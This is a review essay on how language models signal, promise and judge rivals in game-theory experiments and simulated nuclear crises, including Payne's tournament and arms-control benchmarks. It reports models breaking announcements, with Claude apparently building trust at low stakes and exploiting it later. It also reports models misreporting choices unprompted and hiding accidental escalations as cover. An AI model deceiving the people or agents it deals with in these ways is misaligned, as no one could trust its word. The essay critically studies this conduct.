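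An earlier study by two of the same researchers suggests that messages can stabilize cooperation even with little content. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, used the same models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and measured how smoothly average cooperation developed over ten rounds. Messages made it significantly smoother in 17 of 24 combinations of model and setting, and one-word messages did so in 13 of 24. In networks of 50 agents, however, one-word messages sometimes made play more erratic than no messages did. Because the study measured the stability of cooperation, it doesn't show that receivers trusted the messages.

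In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) removed ordinary language from the agents' messages. GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 played the same four types of game, with prompts that made each agent cooperative or selfish. In some games, each agent sent its partner ten numbers with no agreed meaning. In others, a program supplied random numbers instead. If only the presence of numbers mattered, the agents' numbers and the random ones should have had similar effects.

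In single-round games, Buscemi and colleagues tested whether the receiver's action depended on the number that appeared most often in the message. They found a significant link in 21 of 60 tests when agents had written the numbers as messages, where chance alone would give about three. They also found a link in 23 of 57 tests when they had asked the agents for random numbers, but in none of 53 when a program had generated the random numbers. However, the second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's. The first agent's numbers might therefore have influenced both the second agent's reply and the first agent's own later action, which would produce a link without any persuasion.

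The agents mostly sent each other numbers copied from the payoffs. In the most common Snowdrift exchange, a cooperative agent sent a row of 3s, the reward for mutual cooperation, and then cooperated, while a selfish agent sent 5s, the reward for exploiting a cooperator, and then defected. But the same kind of message could precede opposite actions. In Stag Hunt, GPT-4o's cooperative agent sent 4s and received 3s in 18 runs, then cooperated in nine and defected in nine.

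Whether messages helped cooperation depended on the model. Among selfish pairs playing one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages in English raised GPT-4o's cooperation from zero to 14 percent. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated 33 percent of the time with English messages and 74 percent across the other conditions. The prompt told agents to stay in character, which gave selfish agents a reason to argue for defection, and one selfish GPT-4o agent did so openly. Random numbers inserted by the program could also reduce cooperation. Cooperative pairs of Mistral agents cooperated 59 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma with random numbers and 95 percent otherwise.

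### Whether the speakers keep their word

A receiver's response to a promise makes sense only if speakers tend to keep their promises. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play a game for points in which each model chose A or B and wrote a message to the other player. The instructions did not mention deception. The researchers then checked whether the message named the action the model had chosen.

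All 18 models misreported their choices in some conditions. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins only if the other loses, 11 models misreported significantly more often than in a game where every outcome paid zero. Eleven also misreported more often when the other player had yet to move than when that player had already chosen and a lie could achieve nothing. The highest rate in Matching Pennies was about 50 percent. With only two actions, a message that is wrong half the time gives the listener no information, as theory predicts when interests are directly opposed.

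The Stag Hunt results are more relevant to reassurance, because in that game both players do best when they both choose A. B is the safe choice, with a smaller payoff that doesn't depend on the other player. Models announced A and then chose B in 244 trials, and did the reverse in only 66. The false announcement gained the speaker nothing, since B's payoff is fixed, but a partner who believed it and chose A would have received nothing. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves. If so, they broke their promises out of caution, but a partner who trusted them would have lost just as much as if they had meant to exploit the partner.

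Adding the reminder "lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misreporting in Matching Pennies for eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misreporting entirely, but Llama 3 70B still did so at a fairly high rate. A state could not see such a reminder in its rival's prompt, so it would have trouble knowing how far to trust the rival's agent even if it knew which model the agent used. Training also matters, since the reasoning versions of Qwen 3 30B and Mistral Small misreported much more in Matching Pennies than the ordinary versions did. Most of the 18 models are now old, and newer ones routinely reason at length.

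Newer models look more honest in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight models that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The test is based on Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. A sender sees a hidden number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who wants to guess the number exactly. The sender wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount, the bias, which ranges up to 0.12. In theory, a biased sender should reveal only which of a few intervals contains the number, and at a bias of 0.12 there should be just two intervals.

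The models were far more precise than that, typically reporting the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, for example, a true value of 0.50 became 0.62. At the smallest bias, 99.5 percent of reports fell within 0.002 of this sum. Telling a model to maximize its own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. A receiver that knows the rule can subtract the bias and recover the truth, but one that takes the report literally does exactly what the sender wants.

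Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that revealing the truth also gave senders the better payoff, because messages were scored with a receiver that had already learned to correct for each sender's habits. At a bias of 0.12, a sender's expected loss is about 0.014 if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it uses the two vague intervals. The results therefore do not show that these models are honest when honesty lowers their payoff. When the researchers told the models how many intervals theory predicts, the four reasoning models could often state the correct ones, so they were capable of strategic vagueness but did not use it unprompted.

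The two studies of senders are compatible. Models' messages were very informative when the sender's aims differed only slightly from the receiver's and the receiver could correct for the difference, but much less so when one side's gain was the other's loss. A government that hears a rival promise restraint usually doesn't know which situation it is in.

### No costly act to set beside the words

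None of these games lets an agent give something up to prove that it means no harm. Chupilkin lists costly signaling among the features that the security dilemma game leaves out, and Lorè and Heydari propose it as an extension. The experiments can therefore show whether messages change behavior, but not whether models give those messages less weight than they would give disarmament.

The games also lack hidden types. In Chupilkin's, both agents know that each would rather exploit its rival than share peace with it, as a hostile type would. The speaker can therefore use a promise to convey only what it plans to do next. Reassurance between states is harder because a state must convince its rival that it would not attack even if it could do so safely.

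Yoder and Haynes ran a game with students that has hidden types and a costly first move. Language models could play it with a message added before that move. Suppose one-third of players are benign and the stakes are in the range where Kydd's theory predicts that the two types will make different first moves. A listener's estimate of the chance that the other player is benign should then stay close to one-third after a promise, but rise almost to certainty after a cooperative first move. The difference between a model's two estimates would directly measure how much more it trusts the move than the promise.

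The nearest thing to a costly signal in Chupilkin's data is restraint in the first period, which exposes an agent to its worst outcome. When both agents took that risk, peace nearly always lasted, even without messages. This is weak evidence that the agents learned from each other's conduct, because 20 of the 29 games without messages in which both held back in the first period were Sonnet's, and Sonnet never attacked in the baseline.

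## Words and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) asked models in a simulated nuclear crisis to rate a rival's credibility and predict its next move, which none of the simple games did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns, and in every turn each side announced an intention and separately chose an action. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and practiced it, and its rivals escalated. The rivals may have escalated because they believed GPT-5.2 would hold back, so the result doesn't show that they misread the evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the study appeared in February 2026.

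### How a turn worked

Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. One player led State Alpha, which had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. The other led State Beta, which had 347 warheads and a far larger army. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

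Each turn, a model first assessed the crisis and rated its rival's credibility, both on whether the rival's actions matched its announcements and on whether it carried out its threats. It then predicted the rival's next action, and finally announced an intention and chose an action from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave the options values from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population), but the models saw only verbal descriptions. A first nuclear strike on a military target had a value of 450.

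Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only on the next turn, along with what the other had done. An announcement therefore couldn't reassure a rival about the move it described. It could only add to the sender's record. The program displayed this record for the last five turns, with labels such as "MATCHED" and "MAJOR ESCALATION beyond signal", and kept the worst breaches on display for longer. A minister would have to compile such a record before comparing a rival's speeches with its conduct.

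The prompts also gave the models reasons for suspicion, supplying much of the prior for their threat judgments. Alpha's briefing described Beta's leader as erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk, while Beta's described Alpha as an imperialist power determined to keep its global dominance. In one scenario, First Strike Fear, each side read that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack.

### How often the models kept their word

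The table shows how often each model's action matched its announcement, and how its rivals rated it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Matched | Went further | Fell short | Announcements rated highly credible | Resolve rated highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 52 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 10.5 | 51 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 24.2 | 25.8 | 21 | 26 |

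Rivals were fairly accurate in rating how trustworthy each model's announcements were. They rated Gemini's announcements much less trustworthy than the others', and Gemini did something other than what it had announced about twice as often.

Claude's average combines different behavior at low and high stakes. When its actions were worth less than 200 points, 84 percent matched what it had announced and 3 percent went further. Between 200 and 500 points, 70 percent went further, as did 60 percent above 500. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little is at stake and exploiting it later. Some of Claude's private reasoning supports that reading. In one passage Payne quotes, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit that mistake.

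The scoring exaggerates the contrast, however. Payne counted an action as a match if it fell within 50 points of the announcement. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so announcing limited sanctions (20) and then ordering artillery and air strikes (60) counted as a match. The steps are wider higher up, and from 175 to 950 an action one step above the announcement always counts as a mismatch. If the breakdown by stakes uses the same rule, a model that followed its announcements equally loosely at every level would look honest at the bottom of the ladder and deceptive at the top.

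Accidents may also have widened the gaps. Whenever a model chose an option worth 125 points or more, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising the action by one to three steps. In one game whose moves Payne lists, the recorded action is the one after the accident, not the one the model chose. The percentages in the table imply that the models went beyond their announcements roughly 105 times, and there were 46 accidents. If the totals also count actions after accidents, up to two-fifths of those cases could have been caused by accidents rather than by the models' choices.

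### Judging a rival by its record

The models' private assessments often relied on a rival's actions rather than its announcements. Claude described GPT-5.2 as "systematic bluffers" because GPT-5.2 had twice announced nuclear posturing without following through. In another game, Claude noted that its opponent had escalated beyond its announcements in four of the last five turns, but judged that the opponent was genuinely determined to hold the territory. The distinction is useful because a rival can be dishonest about its next move and still mean what it says about its goals.

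Rivals found Claude's habits harder to read. GPT-5.2 once attributed Claude's excesses to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude kept misjudging its own plans. At another point, it recognized that Claude would jump up the escalation ladder whenever doing so suited Claude. Payne reports that rivals failed to adapt to Claude's excesses even though the record available to them showed the pattern.

Claude's actions exceeded its announcements in only about 18 percent of turns, so the five-turn record shown to a rival contained about one breach on average. A rival that only counted how often Claude's actions matched its announcements would have found Claude fairly reliable. To spot the danger, it would have had to compare low-stakes turns with high-stakes turns. The program labeled each breach but did not make that comparison.

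The models' forecasts of their rivals' actions are further evidence of what they believed. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, with almost no tendency to guess too high or too low. GPT-5.2's were off by 97 points, and it underestimated its rivals' aggression by 43 points on average. Gemini's were off by 149 points, but it overestimated its rivals' aggression by 55. GPT-5.2 underestimated a rival by 200 points or more in 11 percent of its forecasts, compared with 8 percent for Gemini and 6 percent for Claude.

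GPT-5.2 probably forecast other models less accurately than its average suggests, because 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts came from a full 40-turn game against its own copy in which neither side went above 125. The averages also pool all opponents, so they don't show whether forecasts of Claude improved as Claude's breaches accumulated.

### Threats in words and in deeds

Payne also examined 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival de-escalated in the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34.

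When their actions didn't match their announcements, GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced, while Claude usually did more. Yet rivals de-escalated after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's. Claude made only 34 threats, so the difference amounts to less than one threat. Payne concludes that the models' records affected how rivals assessed them but not how often rivals backed down.

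We can't tell whether threats had any effect without knowing how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The figures for nuclear actions have the same problem. Rivals de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 actions at 125 points or above, about the same rate as after verbal threats. But this group includes statements as well as physical actions, since announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration counts as an action. After actual nuclear use the rate was lower, at 4 of 28 cases in the most detailed count.

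The rules gave rivals a reason to hold firm even when they believed a threat. In each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that stepped down alone would lose territory. The program also discounted some threats. Threatening to destroy cities had a value of 850, but until one of the players had used a nuclear weapon, it gained only as much territory as a 350-point threat.

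### When rivals believed in restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, three to Claude and one to Gemini. It never went above 450 in any open-ended game. According to Payne, its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively.

Under the territory rule, believing that GPT-5.2 will show restraint could lead a rival to escalate. If the rival is certain that GPT-5.2 will choose 125, then neither side gains anything if the rival also chooses 125, but the rival gains territory in proportion to a gap of 225 if it chooses 350. A rival that fears GPT-5.2 might choose 450 has more reason to hesitate, because choosing 350 would then lose it territory, and nuclear fighting would destroy forces on both sides.

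Such a player resembles the hostile receiver in Kydd's game, so we can't tell from its escalation whether it failed to update. The forecasts are better evidence, and Claude's were the most accurate in the tournament. If Claude escalated after predicting that GPT-5.2 would hold back, it had updated correctly and used that prediction to win.

The models' hostile aims came largely from their instructions. Every game had a designated aggressor, "pressing for advantage". The alliance scenario included a warning that backing down would set off a cascade of defections. Claude said it had to press its advantage because it had the role of aggressor and had been warned that the opportunity might not return.

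Another set of games suggests how much such instructions matter. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, and the demonstrations stopped. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players wrote moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, which may help explain why the first two versions were calmer than Payne's games.

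It is less clear that GPT-5.2's restraint caused its rivals to escalate. Payne compares three games that used the same alliance scenario.

| Players | Highest action by either side | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 turns |

The game between Claude and Gemini was the most violent, but it should have been the calmest if restraint had been the main cause of escalation. Claude also escalated quickly against a copy of itself in another scenario, reaching nuclear use by the fourth turn and a knockout by the seventh. These are single games, and a rerun might go differently, but they fit the simpler explanation that Claude escalated against everyone and GPT-5.2 did the least to stop it.

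GPT-5.2's restraint also differed from reassurance. Its average action in open-ended games was 78, close to the value of a full-scale conventional assault (80). The ladder's steps are uneven, so the average is only a rough guide, but GPT-5.2 was clearly willing to fight. Its rivals could learn about its resolve from its reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but they had much less evidence about whether it would exploit a rival if it could do so safely.

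### Why a credible player looked like a bluffer

GPT-5.2 received the highest ratings for resolve in the tournament, yet Claude called it a bluffer. This is partly because the 51 percent figure combines two kinds of game. In open-ended games, rivals rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Claude. In games with deadlines, where GPT-5.2 escalated much more, the figure rose to 67 percent. Payne uses the combined figure to explain why rivals exploited GPT-5.2 in open-ended games, but the relevant figure for those games is 43 percent.

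Some of the good ratings may have come from GPT-5.2 itself. Its long game against a copy of itself probably supplied about two-fifths of its open-ended turns, and Payne describes both sides' credibility in that game as high. If the averages include that game, Claude and Gemini may have rated GPT-5.2 below 43 percent.

The "resolve" rating is also ambiguous. The appendix describes it as a judgment of whether the rival follows through on conditional threats, while the results describe it as a judgment of whether the rival follows through on stated objectives. A player that says it wants to avoid nuclear war, avoids it, and makes threats it doesn't carry out would rate high under the second definition and low under the first. Rivals could reasonably believe that GPT-5.2 will show restraint but not that it will carry out its threats.

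### When the record misled

Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Its earlier conduct no longer predicted its choices well. In a scenario where defeat meant the end of the regime, GPT-5.2 announced 350 on turn 18 and chose 80. On turn 19 it announced and chose 725, a series of nuclear strikes, and an accident turned this into an all-out attack. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, citing the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions.

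Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but its last announcement was accurate, and Gemini had no chance to read it before the strike. The plainer motive in GPT-5.2's private reasoning was that it was losing on territory with one turn left. As with Yoder's rising states, a record of restraint is informative only while the conditions that produced it last.

Claude made a similar mistake in a 12-turn game. On turn 11, it led by almost four points. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won by a knockout. In another game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, but then forecast only a threat. As in Robinson and colleagues' experiment with misleading advisers, Gemini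 recognized the danger but did not base its answer on it.

### Concessions that nobody made

The ladder included eight concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament, so the study can't show how a rival would have responded to one. The most accommodating option the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time.

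Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompts discouraged backing down. Several scenarios included a warning that it would invite further challenges, and the territory rule penalized whichever side chose the lower option.

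Even if a player had made a concession, it would have meant little as a costly signal in this game. Both players won by taking territory, so a given concession would have lost either player the same number of points. None of the 30 options allowed a state to admit inspectors, and withdrawn forces could return on the next turn.

One game did include something close to reassurance. In First Strike Fear, Claude opened against Gemini by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that its intelligence about an imminent attack was uncertain and that acting on that intelligence could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. By turn 4 it wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an offensive. This was correct, since both had received the same warning. According to Payne, Gemini de-escalated in response to Claude's patience. Claude then built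 up its advantage and won by a knockout.

Gemini may therefore have believed in restraint that proved temporary. In another game with the same scenario, it deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4, after GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three times while gradually escalating. Gemini's choices may have differed because of how its rivals behaved, but Claude and GPT-5.2 differed in many ways besides their opening moves.

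In Payne's games, the models chose when to show restraint, so its effects are mixed up with those of the scenario, the state of play and the opponent's character. To isolate the effect of restraint, an experimenter would have to control when it occurs, for instance by having a scripted program play one side and choose at random whether to withdraw, promise to withdraw or do neither.

### After an accident

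The accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, tested whether a model would try to explain an escalation it hadn't intended, and whether its rival would consider that the escalation might be accidental. Only the affected side received notice that its escalation was unintended, along with a prompt to consider telling its rival, which according to Payne no model ever did.

In some cases the silence was calculated. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw this as an opportunity. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate move. But even an honest player would have had trouble convincing its rival, because any aggressor could claim that an attack was a mistake. De-escalating on the next turn would have been more convincing than an explanation, since an aggressor would not want to give up its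 gains.

Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described it as an opponent with a consistent bias toward escalation and unreliable announcements. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

It was often reasonable to infer that a rival had meant to exceed its announcement. In the middle of the ladder, 70 percent of Claude's actions exceeded its announcements, while the chance of an accident was at most 15 percent. Accidents could therefore explain only about one in five of those excesses, and a rival that assumed Claude had acted deliberately would usually have been right. The assumption was less safe with GPT-5.2, which exceeded its announcements less often, so a judge that weighed each rival's record would have been quicker to suspect an accident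 when GPT-5.2 made a sudden jump.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the accident rule because accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents produced two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. Both were by GPT-5.2, which had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other. These accidents ended the games, so GPT-5.2 had no later turn in which to explain or reverse them. Payne reports that both attacks were accidental, but also cites them as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to go that far, which they can't show.

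### What the critics dispute

The study attracted wide coverage for its finding that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of the games. The LessWrong essay notes that no model chose tactical nuclear use, or a more extreme action, in more than 11 percent of its moves. The figures are compatible because a single nuclear strike in a long game is enough for that game to count toward the 95 percent.

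Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call it a category error to use games between language models to study human conflict. They argue that wargames exist to examine human judgment under pressure, and that a game between models is evidence only about models. They consider Payne's own account more careful than the headlines. Their objection weakens any claim about how ministers would handle a crisis, but it doesn't reduce the value of Payne's study as evidence about models.

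To explain the escalation, Panda and Reddie argue that published writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, and that governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. If this is right, models may have learned much more about making a threat credible than about making or recognizing a credible concession. League and Dawson propose instead that the game's objectives cause the escalation, though they acknowledge that they have too few runs to be sure. Both explanations could be true, since instructions to win may lead a model to use the coercive strategies most common in its training data.

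Payne defends such simulations as a way to explore crises that would be too rare or expensive to study otherwise, provided researchers first check how closely the models' reasoning matches human reasoning. The essay for King's College London adds the more practical reason that models are beginning to advise human strategists. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, also argues that AI could help leaders find where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it.

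In *Position*, Matlin (2026) proposes using such games only to test the models themselves, and says no wargame that relies on language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Payne's tournament is a useful test of that kind. A developer that had watched GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have seen it almost always stay below nuclear use, and would have missed what it did when a deadline approached.

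## Arms races, arms control and verification in wargames and policy questionnaires

The models in Payne's nuclear crisis never chose a concession. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier, slower wargame, which Elbaum and Panter later adapted. In it, models could cut their own forces on any day but built them up instead. Each of the eight nations could take up to three actions a day and send unlimited private or public messages. Building forces raised a nation's military capacity by one point, while disarming lowered it by one but improved the nation's political stability and influence abroad.

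Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Average military capacity rose with every model, whether the game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. When it began with no incident, GPT-4 built up its military but never used violence, so the buildup was not a prelude to attack. In one turn after a cyberattack, Claude 2, playing a nation called Purple, told the accused country that it hoped for "transparent dialogue" and increased its own military capacity on the same day.

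### Did the agents listen to each other?

To test whether messages between agents affected escalation, Rivera and colleagues removed them from the peaceful version and ran it ten times each with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Average escalation did not change significantly. This is only weak evidence that the agents ignored each other's messages, because ten runs can miss a moderate effect, and the messages included both condemnations and reassurances, whose effects could have canceled out.

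Reassurance was also of little use in the wargame because every agent received descriptions of all eight nations each day, and these revealed the nations' intentions. Orange, for example, wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means", including military force, while Yellow believed in peaceful coexistence. In Kydd's game, a signal matters because states don't know each other's type. In the wargame, a peaceful message from Orange should not have persuaded the other agents, and one from Yellow would have added no information.

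At least one agent, GPT-4 without safety training, took a rival's word. Again playing Purple, it wrote that Green's denial of a cyberattack was convincing and that it did not believe Blue's accusation. But the same model justified its actions in another turn with the opening text of *Star Wars*, so its reasoning may not be meaningful.

The published averages don't show what rivals did after a nation disarmed. Rivera and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could compare rivals' actions in the days after a disarmament with those after a peaceful message. The comparison would be imperfect, because agents may have disarmed mainly when relations were already good.

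### A calmer China and a more aggressive one

A wargame about Taiwan came closer to varying a rival's signals. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had teams of national security experts advise the American president during a fictional crisis, and had GPT models simulate such teams. In the second half of the game, an automated American weapon misfires and causes casualties among China's maritime militia. Each team then reads one of two randomly assigned accounts of China's reaction.

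| Evidence about China | "Status quo" account | "Revisionist" account |
|---|---|---|
| Public words | Condemns the United States but calls for calm | Declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters |
| Private words | None reported | A secret speech by Xi Jinping says the time is ripe for reunification |
| Military activity | Militia and coast guard ships pull back; no new deployments, but live-fire exercises to come | Moves to take control of Taiwan's airspace |

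The account of China's behavior changed the choices of the human teams and of every model. It was the most robust of the study's three treatments, with an effect in both versions of the study. In the published version, Lamparth and colleagues compared 107 experts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The weapon's accuracy affected both models, and the crew's training affected neither. In a later version with 214 experts and GPT-4o added, accuracy affected no model and training affected only GPT-3.5.

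So the models responded to evidence about a rival. But China's words and actions changed together. No team read a call for calm without a withdrawal, or a withdrawal without a call for calm, so the models might have reacted to the ships, the speech or the claim to the sea. The calmer account is also confusing. It first describes Chinese maritime forces as still operating close to the American ships, then reports that the militia and coast guard have left the area. A reader could reconcile the two statements by supposing that China's navy stayed.

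Lamparth and colleagues also described the members of some simulated teams as strict pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths. These labels made no significant difference to the models' choices. This suggests that the models are poor stand-ins for human advisers, whose outlook affects how they respond to costly signals. The labels described the models' own side, so the result doesn't show how models judge a rival's character.

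The study's measure of aggressiveness counts almost every action in the second half of the game as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence. A team that gathered intelligence to verify that the Chinese ships had left before deciding what to do would therefore score as more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both chose to gather foreign intelligence more often than GPT-3.5 did.

Newer models also differ from people, especially once the other players have moved. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the briefings and action menus that university students had used in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 percent in the second, which followed a discussion of the first round's results. Each menu had three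 to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17 to 33 percent of the time.

Models may therefore respond to other players' moves quite differently from students. But only one group of students played each actor, so we don't know how often two groups would have agreed. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, although their explanations stressed stability and cooperation and seldom discussed what an adversary might be planning. A model that doesn't consider an adversary's plans is unlikely to consider what a liar would lose by making a concession. However, its written explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice.

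### Whether to sign an arms-control agreement

For the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, Jensen and colleagues wrote 25 arms control scenarios in which a state must decide whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread. They put different countries in the role of that state, which produced about 6,700 answers from each of eight models. All figures in the table are percentages.

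| Model | Declined to cooperate | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Answers that picked the option listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 72 | 77 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 86 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 75 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 57 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52 | 63 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48 | 49 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 63 | 62 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 41 | 48 | 59 |

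ERNIE and GPT were the most cooperative, accepting the agreement in 59 and 56 percent of answers. Gemini and Claude both declined arms control more than half the time, although Gemini chose "no escalation" in crises more often than any other model and Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons.

The paper's sample scenario shows why a refusal reveals little about trust. Environmental and health activists are pressing a nuclear power to join a treaty that bans nuclear tests. Its weapons officials warn that a ban would slow technical progress, possibly to the benefit of rivals. No rival has made a promise or built anything, and the scenario does not mention inspections. A model could reject the treaty because it expects rivals to cheat or because it wants the state to keep testing.

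Each of the two possible answers also includes a reason. The state can join because of pressure from activists, or refuse because it fears falling behind. A model that would join to restrain rivals has to choose the answer that cites activists. Every arms-control prompt also includes an official's opinion, which in this scenario argues against joining. Jensen and colleagues ran no version without such an opinion, so their results can't show how much it influenced the answers.

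Other parts of the benchmark do involve a buildup, but they have other problems. In the proliferation scenarios, a state decides whether to pursue nuclear weapons. The printed example includes threats from several neighbors, yet across these scenarios every model advised against pursuing the weapons at least 99 percent of the time, so a reassuring neighbor could hardly have reduced the rate of arming further. The models in Rivera's game did enter arms races, but the benchmark's models are newer, the weapons are nuclear and the sample prompt mentions that building them would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

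In the non-proliferation scenarios, a state decides how forcefully to act against someone else's nuclear program, and most models usually chose a middle course. The printed example labels a military strike "no intervention" and doing nothing "high intervention". This is probably a misprint, but if the scoring has the same error, some of the results are reversed.

### Cooperation with conditions

Jensen and colleagues reran three of the arms-control scenarios, adding "none of the above" to the two original options and asking models that chose it what they would recommend instead. Models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 times they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. They rejected the listed options much less often in crisis scenarios, in 12 of 64 answers.

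Inspections are an obvious condition for an arms control agreement because they make it harder for a rival to cheat in secret. But a state might instead insist that its rivals sign too, that some weapons be exempt, or that it can withdraw later. These conditions imply different things about trust. A model that requires inspections does not treat a rival's signature as proof that it will comply. A model that only requires rivals to sign may accept their signatures without further checks, and a request for exemptions may have nothing to do with cheating.

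The paper does not quote the 14 proposals. Its coding scheme has a category for continuing to negotiate and agreeing only on revised terms, which could cover any of these conditions, but it has no separate category for verification. The answers therefore show that models often avoid choosing between unconditional agreement and refusal, but not that they demand inspections. The answers come from only three scenarios. The printed one warns about the drawbacks of joining, and if the others resemble it, the scenarios themselves would have encouraged models to propose conditions.

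This result makes the main table harder to interpret. A model that would cooperate only on certain conditions still had to answer yes or no, so two models with the same view could have given different answers. GLM may decline more often than ERNIE because it judges rivals less trustworthy, or because it answers no when its support is conditional. Separate options for joining with inspections and joining if rivals join would help distinguish these explanations, as would describing the same treaty with and without inspectors.

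### Whose pledge, and whose interests

In the same rerun, a quarter of the answers that advised China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, so these models recalled the pledge and used it in advising the country that had made it. A model advising the United States would instead have to judge whether China would keep its word in a war, and it could treat the same pledge as worthless.

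Pledges don't seem to explain how often models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use. Models did so in about 12 percent of answers when advising China and 11 percent when advising India, which has made a similar pledge. The rate was lowest, at 10 percent, for the United States, which has made none. In the one printed answer with China as the rival, Gemini advised the United States to threaten nuclear force and did not mention China's pledge. In that scenario, Chinese conventional strikes destroyed half of the American arsenal, so a pledge about nuclear weapons may have seemed irrelevant.

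The models' answers varied widely with the state they advised. They chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 20 percent when advising Pakistan. On arms control, they declined to cooperate in 82 percent of answers for North Korea and 59 percent for the United Kingdom. Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences biases, because states have different doctrines and face different threats.

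In an older benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on foreign policy decisions. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, the models acted most aggressively when playing the United States, the country for which the newer benchmark's models chose nuclear options least. The two studies used different models and questions, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they make it risky to assume that a model that is cautious on a country's behalf in one setting will be cautious in another.

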